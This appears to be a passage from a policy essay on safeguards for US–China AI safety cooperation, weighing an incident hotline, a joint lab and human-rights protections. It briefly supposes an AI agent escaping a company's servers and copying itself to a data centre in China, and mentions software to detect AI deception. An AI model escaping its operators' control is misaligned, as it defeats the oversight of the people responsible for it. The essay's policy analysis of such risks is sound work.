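Washington could refuse to promise silence about human rights without creating a new institution, though Beijing has called human rights a red line. Article 16 gives no protection here, so Washington would have to impose the rule on itself. It could, for instance, tell its delegates in writing that nothing they agree about AI limits what other American officials may say.

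A separate channel for human rights would let AI specialists concentrate on AI while others raise abuses, but it would do little good if its meetings produced no results. The United States and China had a formal human rights dialogue, but its last known round took place in August 2015. A useful channel would address the cases of named prisoners and set a deadline for each reply, and the State Department could tell Congress which questions China had left unanswered.

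Publishing what the governments share makes it harder for either side to pass on something it couldn't defend in public, and lets rights groups challenge official claims that the cooperation is harmless. Li wants Chinese institutions to publish their research methods and accept outside review, mainly so that foreigners can trust the results. But publishing a tool for reading messages would give it to every police force. The governments should therefore publish a description of what they share, delaying it if it would reveal a security flaw, and keep dangerous software out of the exchange.

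Partners could agree early on grounds for leaving, such as proof that police had used shared material, or reprisals against a scientist who had reported a danger. An early agreement makes it harder for officials who have already invested heavily in the project to keep excusing a partner. Another donor may take a departing partner's place, as happened with Iran's drug programme. The terms should also allow the partners to suspend one activity without ending the rest, much as the UN policy suspends support to the offending units.

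### A hotline and a joint laboratory

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's servers in California and copies itself to a data centre in Guizhou, China. An American duty officer uses the hotline to send her Chinese counterpart a description of the model, the systems it is attacking and the commands that stop it. None of this information identifies a person. The hotline is already ring-fenced, and it ranks near the bottom of the earlier list of activities for how much it could help repression.

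If investigators later suspect that a Uyghur exile released the agent on purpose, the duty officer shouldn't give Beijing the exile's name. Beijing can request it under the two countries' agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases, which lets either side refuse politically motivated requests. A request could take months, but engineers can usually stop an agent without arresting anyone.

Washington can't choose who answers the hotline in China. If Beijing gave the job to the Ministry of Public Security, critics would have a stronger complaint about legitimation. But the warnings would still resemble the medical evacuations that the UN policy exempts, because they are meant to limit an emergency and do little to strengthen the police. The hotline shouldn't close automatically when China commits a new abuse. Closing it would expose people in both countries to accidents and wouldn't free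 any prisoners.

Suppose an American university and a Chinese institute want to open a laboratory that builds software to detect deception by AI agents. Reviewers using the British approach would start with China's record, which they would find very serious. They would then consider how this project could make things worse, and would find that police could use the software to search people's messages for hidden meanings.

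The university could reduce the risk by choosing an institute with no police contracts, leaving out data in Uyghur and Tibetan, and refusing to hand over finished software. But Chinese researchers would still learn how to build such software, and some might later work for a surveillance company. No foreign inspector could check what the police had installed, which would count heavily against the project under the UN's criteria. A serious risk would remain, so the laboratory shouldn't open in this form.

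The two institutions could instead agree on a set of tests, each run its own software at home, and compare the results. This would show whether either system misses dangerous behaviour, but researchers couldn't work on the same code to find out why. A laboratory in Singapore would allow tighter control over the software, although the Chinese researchers would still take home what they learned.

### Are the safeguards for show?

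Rights advocates have good reason to suspect that officials will fill in a form and then do what they had already planned. The Israeli units and Javid's decision both show how much room a screening system can leave for politics. A published safeguard might even make things worse by making the cooperation look more acceptable than it is.

The best way to reduce complicity is to limit what a partner receives. Software that never leaves California can't help the police in Xinjiang. A Chinese institute's promise to keep software away from the police offers almost no protection if nobody can check it. For the same reason, a rule against putting names in hotline messages protects people better than an assurance that nobody will misuse the names.

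Someone outside the negotiating team should also check that the team follows its own rules. An inspector general could read the hotline messages and report any that named a person. Uyghur and Tibetan groups could submit evidence about proposed partners and receive a written answer. They would probably still find some decisions too lenient, but they could demand a reason for each one.

### Would conditions end the talks?

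Supporters of AI safety talks between the United States and China worry about tying the talks to other disputes. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that officials must insulate AI safety from the rest of the countries' economic contest because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". She is writing mainly about tariffs and access to chips, but her reasoning would also count against making a hotline depend on the release of prisoners.

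Keeping the AI talks separate from other disputes is compatible with the safeguards in the table, since none of them makes the hotline depend on better treatment of Uyghurs. Several require nothing from Beijing. Washington can screen its own partners, publish a list of what it shares and decline to promise silence. Separation also limits what Beijing can ask for, because China can't then make the talks conditional on an American vote at the UN Human Rights Council.

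Some conditions could still do damage. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks might become another way to contain China. A public blacklist of Chinese institutes would strengthen that suspicion. A rule that applied to both sides would be easier to defend. It could, for example, bar contractors for either country's police and intelligence services from joint technical work. Washington would lose expertise because some American companies would be excluded too, but their exclusion would make the rule harder to dismiss as containment.

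A rule against naming individuals would be much easier to include now, while the details of the new incident channel are unsettled, than after the first emergency, when Chinese police might already be waiting for a name. Before the September summit, Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, from the German Marshall Fund, advised the two governments to expect little but to start building channels they will need later.
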